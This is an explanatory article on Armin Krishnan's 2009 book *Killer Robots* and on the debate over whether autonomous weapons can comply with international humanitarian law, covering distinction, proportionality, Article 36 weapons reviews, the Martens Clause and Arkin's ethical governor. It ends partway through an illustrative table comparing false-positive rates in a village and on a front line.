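# Armin Krishnan's legal analysis of autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law

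## What did Krishnan examine, and which rules of war apply?

*Killer Robots: Legality and Ethicality of Autonomous Weapons* (2009) is a book by the security scholar Armin Krishnan about weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Among other questions, Krishnan asked whether armed forces could lawfully use them. The answer depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the laws of war, which governs how the parties fight a war, whichever of them started it. Most of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons. Its drafters wrote for commanders, pilots and gun crews, and much of the legal debate is about how the rules apply when a machine takes over part of the job.

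### The author and the book

Krishnan's curriculum vitae (2019) lists a first degree in political science, sociology and philosophy from Munich, a master's in intelligence and international relations from Salford, and a 2006 doctorate from Salford on the privatization of military work. He is now an associate professor at East Carolina University and directed its security studies programme from 2016 to 2025, according to the university's page *Dr. Armin Krishnan*. He did not train as a lawyer, but his interest in the law centred on regulation. In 2009 he published the article "Automating War: The Need for Regulation". In September 2010 he spoke at the Swedish National Defence Academy on robotics and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which states later took up the subject of autonomous weapons.

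Krishnan's 204-page book has six chapters. The first three cover the history of military robots, the artificial intelligence that could make weapons autonomous, and how robots may transform war. Only the fourth is about the law. The fifth covers ethics, and the sixth covers future dangers and arms control, followed by a timeline of military robotics. Krishnan started from the view that modern societies tolerate fewer and fewer deaths among their own soldiers, which gives armies a reason to send machines instead. He thought that limited use of autonomous weapons might make war less lethal, but he feared that political leaders would not understand what they were acquiring. According to the publisher's abstract, engineers will no doubt solve the technical problems, and legal and ethical concerns are likely to be the greatest obstacles.

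Few people outside the armed forces and a small circle of specialists were writing about autonomous weapons in 2009. In 2010 Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, complained that human rights and humanitarian organizations had barely examined the subject. That changed in 2012, when Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. Human Rights Watch described Krishnan's book as "comprehensive" and cited thirteen of its 204 pages. This account of the book rests mainly on those pages, together with reviews and Krishnan's later writing.

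Early reviewers mostly recommended Krishnan's book as an introduction to a new field. Its publisher reprints extracts from two reviews. *Choice*, a journal for academic librarians, rated the book "highly recommended" and suggested it for courses on engineering ethics and unmanned systems. The *Australian Defence Force Journal* recommended it to policymakers, researchers entering the field, and libraries in applied philosophy, military systems engineering and security policy. Publishers select favorable extracts, so the praise is weak evidence of the book's quality. The extracts are more useful for showing which readers the reviewers had in mind. Neither extract mentions lawyers or assesses the legal chapter.

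The lawyer Marten Zwanenburg reviewed Krishnan's book for the journal *Human Rights & Human Welfare* in *Marten Zwanenburg on Killer Robots* (2010). Vik Kanwar, then an assistant professor at Jindal Global Law School in India, discussed it in *Post-Human Humanitarian Law* (2011), a review essay that also covered P.W. Singer's *Wired for War*, William Boothby's *Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*, and the roboticist Ronald Arkin's *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. Kanwar argued that the problem for IHL is the gradual removal of humans from the battlefield, not the arrival of robots. He drew this from all four books, so it isn't a verdict on Krishnan's fourth chapter in particular, but it does narrow the legal question to attacks in which no person looks at the target and applies the rules. A remotely piloted drone raises few new problems under the rules on attacks because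 a person still does both.

### What Krishnan meant by an autonomous weapon

Krishnan defines autonomy, in Human Rights Watch's paraphrase, as the ability of a machine to operate without human supervision (p. 4). Nearly every unmanned vehicle has some autonomy in this sense, if only the ability to fly home when something breaks. At the upper end of the scale, he writes, a fully autonomous weapon would "identify targets and … trigger itself" (p. 5).

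He adds a category on pages 43 and 44 that complicates this. A machine with "pre-programmed autonomy" carries out a particular function by following instructions from its designer or user, with little or no capacity to depart from them. His example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that navies mount on ships as a last defence against incoming missiles. The US Navy first installed it in 1980. The Navy says the gun performs its own "search, detect, evaluation, track, engage and kill assessment functions", which covers everything from noticing the missile to checking that it is gone.

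The Phalanx identifies targets and triggers itself, so by the wording on page 5 it looks fully autonomous. But Human Rights Watch read pages 43 and 44 as placing it below full autonomy, and took the same view. It relied on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who calls a machine "automatic" when it runs through a set sequence in a structured environment, and "autonomous" when it operates in an open one and adjusts to what its sensors pick up. On this view, the Phalanx is not a true autonomous weapon because it cannot vary its behaviour enough, even if no human approves each shot.

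Krishnan returned to the problem in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Future of War*, a 2013 essay for the website E-International Relations. He now described autonomy as the capability to carry out a core mission "with little or no human supervision", and said outright that it is a spectrum and hard to define. Automated air defences and smart mines, he wrote, can count as autonomous because they identify targets and trigger themselves. He thought them unsuited to attack, since they cannot move about, recognize only a narrow set of targets, and need people to switch them on and reload them. He then sorted autonomous weapons by how they come to strike a particular target:

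- A weapon may go after one target that a human picked in advance. Krishnan's example is the cruise missile, which he calls the oldest autonomous weapon.
- A weapon may follow fixed rules, for instance to attack only objects with certain characteristics, in a certain area, under certain circumstances.
- A weapon may learn from trial and error and change its own behaviour. Krishnan calls this "true autonomy" and thought that such machines would be very hard to control.

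Legal writers now mostly use a simpler definition of an autonomous weapon, as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This excludes the cruise missile, because a human chose its target. It includes the Phalanx whenever its crew lets it fire by itself, and it also includes a learning machine. The choice of definition changes what people appear to disagree about. In 2012 Human Rights Watch could write that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, although by the simpler definition navies had carried them for three decades. The simpler definition also fits the law better, because the rules on attacks depend on what a weapon strikes and what someone knew beforehand, and very little on how clever the machine is.

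### The rules on attacks

Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, group the limits that IHL sets on these weapons into rules on weapons and methods of warfare, requirements for legal reviews and advice, and frameworks for holding states and individuals responsible. Krishnan's legal argument mostly concerns how forces conduct attacks. Human Rights Watch identifies distinction, proportionality and military necessity as the main rules on conducting attacks. A full account must also include precautions in attack.

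Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objects. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military ones. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Article 51(4) extends the duty to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker does not target civilians but fails to aim properly at a military target. An artillery commander who shells a whole town because enemy soldiers are somewhere inside it breaks this rule. So does one who fires a rocket too inaccurate to direct at a specific military target, or who uses a weapon whose effects nobody can limit. The fault in the first case is how the commander used the guns, while in the others it is the weapon itself. The lawyer Michael Schmitt (2013) draws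 the same distinction, using the example of a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can use it unlawfully by shooting a civilian.

Under the rule of distinction, an attack on a military target can be lawful even if it kills civilians nearby, but the rule of proportionality limits that harm. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If a single enemy sniper is firing from the roof of an apartment block full of families, he is a lawful target, but a commander who destroys the whole building to stop him almost certainly breaks the rule. The case would be much harder to judge if the building housed the enemy's army headquarters.

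The wording of this article matters for machines. Both the civilian harm and the military gain are forecasts, so the law judges an attacker on what a reasonable person would have expected at the time, not on how many people died. The article gives no number or formula for weighing civilian lives against military gain. Human Rights Watch calls the assessment a "subjective balancing", which is fair, but it also summarizes the rule as a ban on attacks in which civilian harm "outweighs" military benefit. That is stricter than the treaty, because the word "excessive" leaves a commander more room than a simple weighing would, though lawyers still argue about how much.

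Article 57 sets out what attackers must do before and during an attack to obey the other two rules. They must take constant care to spare civilians. Those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. For example, if cutting a railway at either of two points would stop the enemy's trains, the attacker should bomb a bridge in open country rather than a station in a town. Attackers must warn civilians in advance when an attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit it. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot about to strike a column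 of army trucks, for instance, must break off after seeing children climb down from them.

"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so a headquarters with hours to plan must do more than a patrol under fire. The article applies to the commanders and crews who plan and decide on attacks. If a weapon selects its target an hour after launch, someone must still have verified the target, or the weapon must be able to stop itself. The passages that Human Rights Watch cites do not show how much attention Krishnan gave to this article.

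Military necessity, Krishnan writes, dictates that an army use force against the enemy only "to the extent necessary for winning the war" (p. 91). No single article of the Protocol sets out this principle, but many reflect it. Article 41 is the clearest example. It forbids attacks on soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to defend themselves, and killing them would not help win the war.

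Krishnan's sentence describes how military necessity limits the use of force, but the principle is also the reason the law tolerates killing in war at all. Over the centuries, officers have tried to use it as an excuse. Under modern law, a commander cannot plead necessity to justify breaking another rule, because the states that drafted those rules had already taken military needs into account. Necessity therefore cannot justify using a weapon that fails the test of distinction, even if that weapon is the quickest way to win.

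### Who has to obey

Additional Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it, and several countries with advanced military robotics, including the United States and Israel, have not. Customary law fills most of this gap because it binds even states that never signed the treaty. A rule becomes customary law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Human Rights Watch, following the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), treats distinction, proportionality and military necessity as customary. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also lists precautions in attack.

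Schmitt considers a rule's appearance in two documents strong evidence that it is customary law. One is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. The other is the handbook that the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard issue to their commanders. The handbook carries weight because the United States is not a party to the Protocol. The US government can hardly say that a rule applies only to others when its own armed forces instruct their officers to follow it. An American captain who switches a Phalanx to automatic therefore has the same basic duties as a British captain, whose country has ratified the Protocol.

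Experts agree less about Article 36 of the Protocol, which requires states to check that new weapons are legal before using them. Human Rights Watch reports that some experts consider this duty customary law and others consider it only good practice, although the United States carries out such reviews anyway.

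## Does existing law already forbid autonomous weapons, and what must a weapons review check?

No treaty bans autonomous weapons as a class. Human Rights Watch accepted this in 2012 and so asked for a new treaty. States were still considering one when the international lawyer Russell Buchan surveyed the subject in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026). Existing law could still forbid a particular autonomous weapon if a treaty on another kind of weapon happens to cover it, or if it breaks one of the general rules that apply to all weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to check for both in a weapons review.

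Krishnan probably believed that existing law did not ban autonomous weapons outright. He writes that states might have to restrict them from the outset, "or maybe even prohibit" them (p. 92), which would be odd if he thought they were already illegal. He also proposed ways to regulate military robots through international law. The passages of his legal chapter that Human Rights Watch quotes deal with machine perception and military necessity. None of them discusses which treaties might apply or mentions Article 36, and they do not show whether he expected weapons reviews to stop the worst autonomous weapons.

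### Treaties on particular weapons

Anderson and Waxman point out in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017) that very few weapons have a treaty of their own. Mines are one exception, and they are the closest thing to an autonomous weapon that treaties already regulate. Nobody decides at the moment of the explosion whether the victim is a soldier. Marchant, Allenby and colleagues write in *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011) that a mine counts as a robot by some definitions, because it senses something and responds with lethal force.

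States first regulated such devices at the Hague in 1907, in a convention on "automatic submarine contact mines", which explode when a ship touches them. The convention forbids drifting mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. The drafters worried that a weapon would keep killing after its user lost control of it, which is close to the modern worry, so they limited how long it could stay dangerous. But the convention covers only contact mines, so it does not apply to the US Navy's CAPTOR, a sea mine that can fire a torpedo at a submarine by itself.

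The CCW's mine protocol, amended in 1996, covers munitions on or near the ground that explode because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. It regulates where armies may lay them and requires some types to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans mines that a person sets off, but not similar charges that a soldier detonates by command. The ban therefore depends on the absence of a human decision, which makes it the closest any treaty comes to banning autonomy itself.

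Mine law still covers very few autonomous weapons. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry robot that detects people in the border zone with North Korea, has a machine gun and a grenade launcher. Even in the automatic mode that an engineering magazine reported in 2007, it would shoot at people rather than explode under them, so it isn't a mine. A drone that lands beside a road and blows up when a truck passes might count as a mine under the CCW protocol, but the same drone circling overhead would not. The Ottawa treaty also doesn't bind the United States, China or Russia, which never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving.

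The biological and chemical weapons conventions ban the payload, regardless of who or what chooses the target. An aircraft carrying nerve gas would therefore be illegal whether it was autonomous or piloted. Treaties on incendiary weapons and cluster munitions likewise limit what a state may load onto an autonomous machine.

Autonomy is harder to write into a treaty of this kind. The University of Queensland's *Autonomous weapon systems* describes it as a function that many weapons can have to varying degrees and that may depend on how a force uses the weapon. An inspector can identify a cluster bomb by taking it apart, but two identical missile batteries may differ only in whether the crew has switched on the automatic mode.

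### When a weapon is unlawful as such

That leaves the general rules, which Schmitt applied to autonomous weapons in his 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch. His argument depends on distinguishing weapons that are unlawful as such from the unlawful use of lawful weapons. He notes that if Human Rights Watch were right that no autonomous weapon could ever comply with the law, all such weapons would already be illegal and a ban would add nothing. He then argues that autonomy alone meets none of the grounds on which a weapon can be unlawful as such.

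One ground for banning a weapon is needless suffering. Article 35 of the Protocol forbids weapons that aggravate soldiers' injuries for no military purpose, such as bombs whose fragments surgeons cannot easily find. An autonomous vehicle that dropped such bombs would be unlawful only because of the bombs. The rule concerns the injury a weapon causes, and a bullet makes the same wound whether a soldier or a computer fires it.

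A weapon is also unlawful as such if nobody can aim it at a military target. Schmitt compares autonomous weapons to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1990–91 Gulf War. Firing them at cities was plainly illegal, but the missile itself was lawful because Iraq could also have fired it at troops in open desert or at very large bases. Schmitt applies the same reasoning to an autonomous weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers at all. An army could lawfully use it against a tank formation in a remote desert, and a navy could lawfully launch it from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes, because no civilians would be there.

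The remaining ground for forbidding a weapon is that its effects cannot be controlled. The standard example is a contagious disease, which keeps spreading after it infects the enemy's troops. Schmitt adds the example of malware that finds and attacks military networks by itself but is likely to spread into civilian ones. Again, a particular autonomous weapon could fail this test, but most would not.

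Schmitt concludes that an autonomous weapon is very unlikely to be unlawful as such, and that its legality will nearly always depend on how a force uses it. This is a convincing answer to the claim that the whole class is illegal, because a single lawful use is enough to defeat that claim. It is a weaker answer to the fear behind the claim. Schmitt judges a weapon by its intended use, and he accepts that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful as such if it cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. He also accepts that a weapon without this ability must have some limit on its range, area or operating time that keeps it away from civilians. Human Rights Watch was mainly concerned with weapons used among civilians. It observed that the states most likely to field autonomous weapons had recently been fighting insurgents who wore no uniforms and lived among civilians. The legality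 of using autonomous weapons in such conflicts therefore depends largely on whether a machine can tell the two apart, which is a question about technology as well as law.

### The Martens Clause

Human Rights Watch also argued that a weapon can be unlawful under the Martens Clause even if it breaks no other rule. This argument does not depend on what machines can do. The clause dates from the Hague conference of 1899 and now appears in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I. It says that in cases no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The International Court of Justice gave the argument some support in 1996, when it called the clause an effective means of dealing with the rapid evolution of military technology.

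As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch cited a survey that Ronald Arkin, a supporter of autonomous weapons, had helped to conduct. More than half of the participants found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take life, whether in open warfare or in covert operations. Arkin warned that the sample could only be used to describe opinions, and Human Rights Watch conceded that such evidence does not create law. In 2012 it wrote that the weapons "might contravene" the Martens Clause, but in a later report it argued that they would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

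Schmitt replies that the Martens Clause applies, by its own terms, only where treaty law is absent. There was little treaty law on weapons when the clause was written in 1899, but there is now a great deal, including the general rules in the Protocol. He thinks it would be exceptionally rare for a future weapon to comply with all of that law and still be illegal under the clause.

The two sides disagree about what it means for a treaty to "cover" a case. Human Rights Watch treats autonomous weapons as uncovered because no treaty deals with them specifically, while Schmitt thinks the general rules on attacks already cover them. Buchan finds that states have mostly not accepted the Martens Clause as a separate test of a weapon's legality. Two judges of the International Court of Justice argued for something like that test in 1996, but in dissent. The United States told a CCW meeting in 2015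 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon. Buchan prefers to treat the clause as an aid to interpreting other rules. That is probably the best account of current law, and it means that public revulsion can influence how lawyers read an unclear rule but cannot ban a weapon by itself.

### The stages of a weapons review

Article 36 covers every step by which a state obtains a new weapon, from the first study to entry into service. Suppose an army wants an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that selects its own targets, an example Buchan uses. The duty to review begins as soon as the state studies the idea, although a brief review is enough at that stage. A closer review follows once engineers start to build the vehicle and have test results. If the army buys the vehicle from abroad, it cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's approval. The United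 Kingdom conducts its own review even of equipment that another country's forces already use. The last review comes before the vehicle enters service and can be shorter if the earlier ones went well.

The reviewers first ask whether the vehicle is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, in which case Article 36 applies. They then look for a specific treaty or customary rule against it and, if they find none, turn to the general rules. They judge the vehicle by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon can be misused.

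A review can approve a weapon for some circumstances and not others, because Article 36 requires states to determine whether its use would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". Tests might show that the vehicle reliably tells soldiers from civilians at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in the rain. Reviewers could then approve it with conditions, which commanders would receive as a checklist.

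A review can also fail because it examines too little. Human Rights Watch reports that US military lawyers saw no need to review the armed Predator drone because they had already approved the unarmed drone and the Hellfire missile. Schmitt answers that US policy now requires reviews of whole weapon systems and of significant modifications. Israel's Iron Dome detects incoming rockets, calculates where they will land and intercepts them. Buchan would treat the whole system, from radar to missile, as one weapon.

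Buchan argues that even software that only recommends targets is a "means of warfare" and needs a review, because it feeds directly into attacks. During the war in Gaza that began in 2023, Israel used one such system, Lavender, to mark suspected militants and another, Gospel, to identify buildings to attack. Humans made the final decisions, so these are not autonomous weapons. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so such software could go unreviewed under its policy.

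### Testing the targeting rules

Lawyers disagree about whether a review should also cover distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Schmitt says it generally should not, because proportionality depends on who is near the target and what the attack would gain, and nobody can know either while the weapon is still in a laboratory. He makes an exception for weapons such as malware built for one particular attack, where the harm is predictable. Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to consider distinction, proportionality and military necessity for every autonomous weapon.

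The case for including the targeting rules in the review is stronger when the machine picks the target. A reviewer can approve a rifle without asking whether it distinguishes civilians from soldiers, because the soldier who fires it will do that. If software makes that distinction, the ability to make it is part of the weapon, and a commander in the field has no way to examine the code. The review may be the last time a lawyer and an engineer look at it together. The wording of Article 36 also supports including the targeting rules, since it requires states to check a weapon against the Protocol and "any other rule of international law" that binds them, with no exception for the rules on attacks.

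Buchan takes a middle position. He leaves the targeting rules mainly to commanders, who know the situation, but he wants reviewers to examine whether a weapon makes those rules harder to obey and to attach conditions if it does. Schmitt's own argument partly supports this, because if a weapon for use in cities is unlawful unless it can recognize civilians, someone has to test whether it can. His objection is stronger for proportionality. Engineers can measure how well a machine estimates the number of people in a building, but no test can settle in advance how many deaths would be excessive in an attack nobody has yet planned.

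A more basic question is whether Article 36 covers these machines. Thompson Chengeta asked this in the title of a 2016 article in the UC Davis Journal of International Law and Policy. Liu's *Categorization and legality of autonomous and remote weapons systems* had already questioned whether they should be understood as weapons. The drafters had in mind tools that people use, while a machine that chooses whom to attack is in some respects more like a soldier, and states do not put soldiers through weapons reviews. But exempting a machine from review because it is too autonomous would defeat the article's purpose, and the text does not require it. Buchan counts as a weapon any instrument that can carry out attacks, and Schmitt classes autonomous weapons as means of warfare.

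### Software that changes after approval

Article 36 covers "new" weapons, which can include existing weapons that have been modified. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. An army would need another review if it modified software that defends its own networks so that it also pursues attackers into theirs, but not if it made a drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan therefore rejects the view that states must review autonomous weapons continuously. Australia's official 2024 guide is stricter and extends the review of these weapons through their whole service life.

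The material-change test works well for a planned upgrade, because someone knows when it happens, but badly for a machine that keeps learning in the field. Many small changes, none of which looks material, may make the machine very different from the version reviewers approved, and its users may notice only after it has attacked the wrong target. Unless an army freezes the learning before deployment or keeps testing the machine in service, the approval will soon no longer match the weapon in use.

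Even software that never changes is hard to review. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so good test results may reflect luck or the choice of test conditions. An enemy can also exploit the system, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. Buchan puts the burden on technical experts to show that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, reviewers may have to confine the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or insist on direct human control. If such restrictions would not be enough, reviewers may have to reject the system.

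### Which states hold reviews

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I and must therefore review new weapons, but few seem to do so. In 2012 Human Rights Watch could name seven countries with formal procedures: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Buchan's article gives a 2019 figure of fewer than twenty. States usually keep their reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, and outsiders cannot judge how thorough the reviews are. France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures.

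Among states outside the Protocol, only Israel and the United States are known to hold reviews. Schmitt believes that customary law obliges them to review new weapons before use. Neither government has said so. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful weapons but does not call them a duty, and the United States has expressly denied that Article 36 is customary law. Buchan finds a narrower obligation in the Geneva Conventions, which require every state to "respect and to ensure respect" for IHL. In his view, a state cannot meet this requirement without checking a weapon before fielding it, though the check need not begin while the weapon is still being studied.

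### US policy

The United States has regulated autonomous weapons since 2012 through Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive is an internal policy, so the department can change it without asking Congress or other countries. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows for weapons that choose their own targets and sets out how the department may approve them, so a human does not have to approve every shot, as people sometimes assume.

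The 2012 version exempted some systems from senior approval. These included supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks, if they do not select humans as targets, and systems that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment. Other autonomous weapons needed approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, in addition to the legal reviews. The department reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept both the phrase about human judgment and the two rounds of senior approval. The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior approvals, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. In December 2024 Congress ordered the department to report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

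## Could an autonomous weapon obey the rules of distinction and proportionality?

Krishnan doubted in 2009 that machines could follow the rule of distinction in the wars of the time. Telling a harmless civilian from an armed insurgent, he wrote, could be "beyond anything machine perception could possibly do" (p. 99). He added that insurgents could easily trick a robot by hiding their weapons or exploiting the limits of its senses and behaviour. Human Rights Watch, which quotes this passage, also cites pages 98 and 99 for the "frame problem", in which a robot's software gives it an incomplete understanding of its surroundings, leading to "faulty behavior".

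Strictly speaking, a weapon can neither obey the law nor break it, because "only human beings are addressees" of IHL, as the lawyer Marco Sassòli points out in a quotation included in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025). The legal question is therefore whether commanders can use the weapon and still meet their own duties. A weapon with poor perception may be lawful if commanders use it only where that weakness does no harm, so Krishnan's doubts matter more in some places than in others.

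### The frame problem

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, explains the frame problem with a story by Daniel Dennett. A robot has to fetch a battery from a room that also contains a bomb. It pulls out the wagon carrying the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and destroys the robot. Its engineers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions before it moves. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. Their last robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb destroys it too while it is listing the irrelevant ones.

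A person would see at once that the bomb is on the wagon and the colour of the walls does not matter. A weapon without this ability would either fire without accounting for the bystanders or never finish its calculations about them. Klincewicz thought that engineers might solve the problem with networks that use statistical association instead of step-by-step deduction, but in 2015 he considered sophisticated programs of that kind "merely a promissory note".

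That assessment is out of date. Neural networks are now the standard way to build software that interprets images and language. They do not deduce consequences one by one, so they rarely freeze like Dennett's later robots and are more likely to fail like the first, by acting promptly on a picture of the world that omits something important. Krishnan's worry about faulty behaviour therefore still applies, but the usual 2009 explanation for it fits today's machines less well.

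Klincewicz worried mainly about security. He argued that software complex enough to judge what is relevant in a battle will contain more errors, and that each error may give a hacker a way in. Unlike the insurgent in Krishnan's example, who fools the robot by hiding a rifle under a coat, a hacker might take control of it.

### Did Krishnan change his mind?

Krishnan sounds much more confident in his 2013 essay for E-International Relations. He writes that a machine that follows fixed rules, one of the three kinds of autonomous weapon he describes, "can be made to conform to the laws of war" if its designers build in certain safeguards. He also says that autonomous weapons in general can comply with ethical standards in war: "Of course, they can."

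Krishnan was mostly writing about different settings, so this is less of a reversal than it looks. His doubts on page 99 concern insurgents who look like civilians, while the rule-following machine of 2013 attacks only narrowly specified targets in a limited area. He still thought that such machines, which he called "dumb robots", could not adapt and that an enemy who worked out their limits could easily defeat them. He also warned that an offensive weapon operating among civilians might misidentify its targets and so cause war crimes by accident.

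Krishnan had already taken a similar view soon after the book appeared. He saw no legal problem in letting an autonomous weapon attack a tank or fighter jet it could reliably identify, as long as bystanders were not at risk. The ideal case was an armoured column crossing uninhabited country, which NATO might have faced in the 1980s. But the enemies Western armies were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan used civilian cars and trucks, and sometimes horses.

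His view of the technology shifted somewhat. In the book he called human-level machine intelligence "the Holy Grail in AI research: highly desirable, but still unattainable" (p. 48). By 2013 he reported forecasts that it could arrive by 2029 or even within a decade, though he expected machine intelligence to remain tied to particular contexts. He also became more hopeful about weapons that hunt one chosen person. He suggested that a tiny drone might identify its victim by face or DNA and kill no one else. A human would already have decided that this person was a lawful target, so the drone would not have to tell fighters from civilians in general.

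### The argument from human understanding

Human Rights Watch thought that better sensors would not be enough. In its example, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognize her fear and hold fire, while a machine might register one person charging and two others armed. Similarly, a robot sentry that has just shot an intruder would have to tell whether the intruder is pretending to be hurt or is too badly wounded to fight, in which case a second shot would be unlawful. The philosopher Robert Sparrow examines the related problem of recognizing surrender in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*.

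Human Rights Watch takes part of its argument from Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, who write that a system without emotions could not predict people's emotions or actions "based on its own states". This is true, but it rules out only one method of prediction. A machine might learn from many examples that adults who run towards children with toys are rarely attacking anyone. Its lack of feelings does not settle whether it could do so reliably in a war, which would have to be tested.

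Human Rights Watch's argument about proportionality is stronger. It imagines an autonomous aircraft that correctly locates an enemy leader in a city. Cars are passing and a school bus may turn into the street, so the expected harm to civilians changes from moment to moment. The aircraft must also judge the military value of killing the leader, which depends on who the leader is and how the war is going. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I calls proportionality a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. Human Rights Watch concludes that no simple algorithm could replace this judgement.

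Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, suggested a partial solution: keeping autonomous weapons away from targets that appear unexpectedly, but perhaps using them against very valuable ones, because the law permits more civilian harm when the military gain is large. Human Rights Watch replied that Thurnher had not considered valuable targets that appear unexpectedly, such as the leader in its own example. A commander who knew in advance where the leader would be could weigh the harm before launch, but would still need a way to call off the attack when the bus arrived.

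### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin tried to turn the rules into software. His "ethical governor" is a program that checks each attack before the weapon fires. As Human Rights Watch describes it, the check has two steps:

1. The governor asks a series of yes-or-no questions. If the attack would break the laws of war or the force's rules of engagement, for instance because the target is a civilian, the weapon may not fire. If the attack would not, the weapon may still fire only if its orders require it to attack that target.
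2. The governor puts numbers on the chance of a militarily effective strike and on the likely damage to civilians, and an algorithm combines them with what the sensors report. The weapon may fire only if the attack satisfies every constraint and "minimizes collateral damage in relation to the military necessity of the target".

Arkin argued that robots fitted with such a governor could comply with the law better than soldiers do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it need not shoot first when unsure, and it can process more information faster. But he conceded that it was too early to know whether the design would work. Park, in a synopsis headed *Ronald C. Arkin*, notes that Arkin started from a hypothetical in which all the other necessary technologies already exist. One of these is the ability to recognize a civilian. The governor can forbid an attack on someone the sensors have labelled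 a civilian, but it cannot correct a wrong label, so it does not resolve Krishnan's doubt about perception.

Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticized the design in *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013). They objected to words that make a program sound more capable than it is. The "guilt" function in Arkin's robot, for example, is a single number that rises each time a human reports an ethical violation. When the number passes a set level, the robot stops firing, much as a thermostat cuts off the heating.

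Sharkey and Suchman also divide proportionality into an easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon so that it does the least damage to people nearby, and a hard one, deciding whether to attack at all, given what the attack would gain. Arkin's second step mostly addresses the easy problem. The smallest possible harm can still be excessive, as when the only way to destroy one parked truck is to demolish an occupied hospital. To refuse that strike, the governor would need a figure for the truck's military value, and a human would have to supply that figure or the method for calculating it.

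### Schmitt's reply

Schmitt accused Human Rights Watch of holding machines to a higher standard than people. Fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, he noted, and rifles are not considered indiscriminate even though the disguise sometimes works. Pilots routinely fire at targets beyond visual range, where they cannot read anyone's emotions. Humans also misread what they can see. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

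These cases show that human control does not guarantee correct targeting, but not that a machine would do better in a village. The computer on the Vincennes had to measure whether an aircraft was gaining height, which is far easier than judging whether a man with a shovel is burying a bomb.

Schmitt mainly replied that an army may use a machine that cannot recognize civilians where there are none. Elsewhere, the machine must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants and, under Article 50(1) of the Protocol, treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An attacker may proceed despite slight doubt, but must hold back if the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate.

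A machine would need this rule in numerical form. Schmitt suggests that software could lower the probability that someone is a fighter if its sensors detect a child, and raise it if they detect a weapon or see the person fire a missile. Humans would set the acceptable level of doubt for each situation, since more doubt is tolerable in the middle of a battle than in a quiet district. He admits that such software would be very hard to write.

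### An illustration of distinction

An example with invented figures shows why the setting matters so much. Suppose an image recognizer flags 95% of the fighters it sees and wrongly flags 2% of the civilians, and it scans 1,000 people in each of two places.

| | Village | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters present | 10 | 900 |
| Civilians present | 990 | 100 |
| Fighters flagged, on average | 9.5 | 855 |
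| Civilians flagged, on average | 19.8 | 2 |
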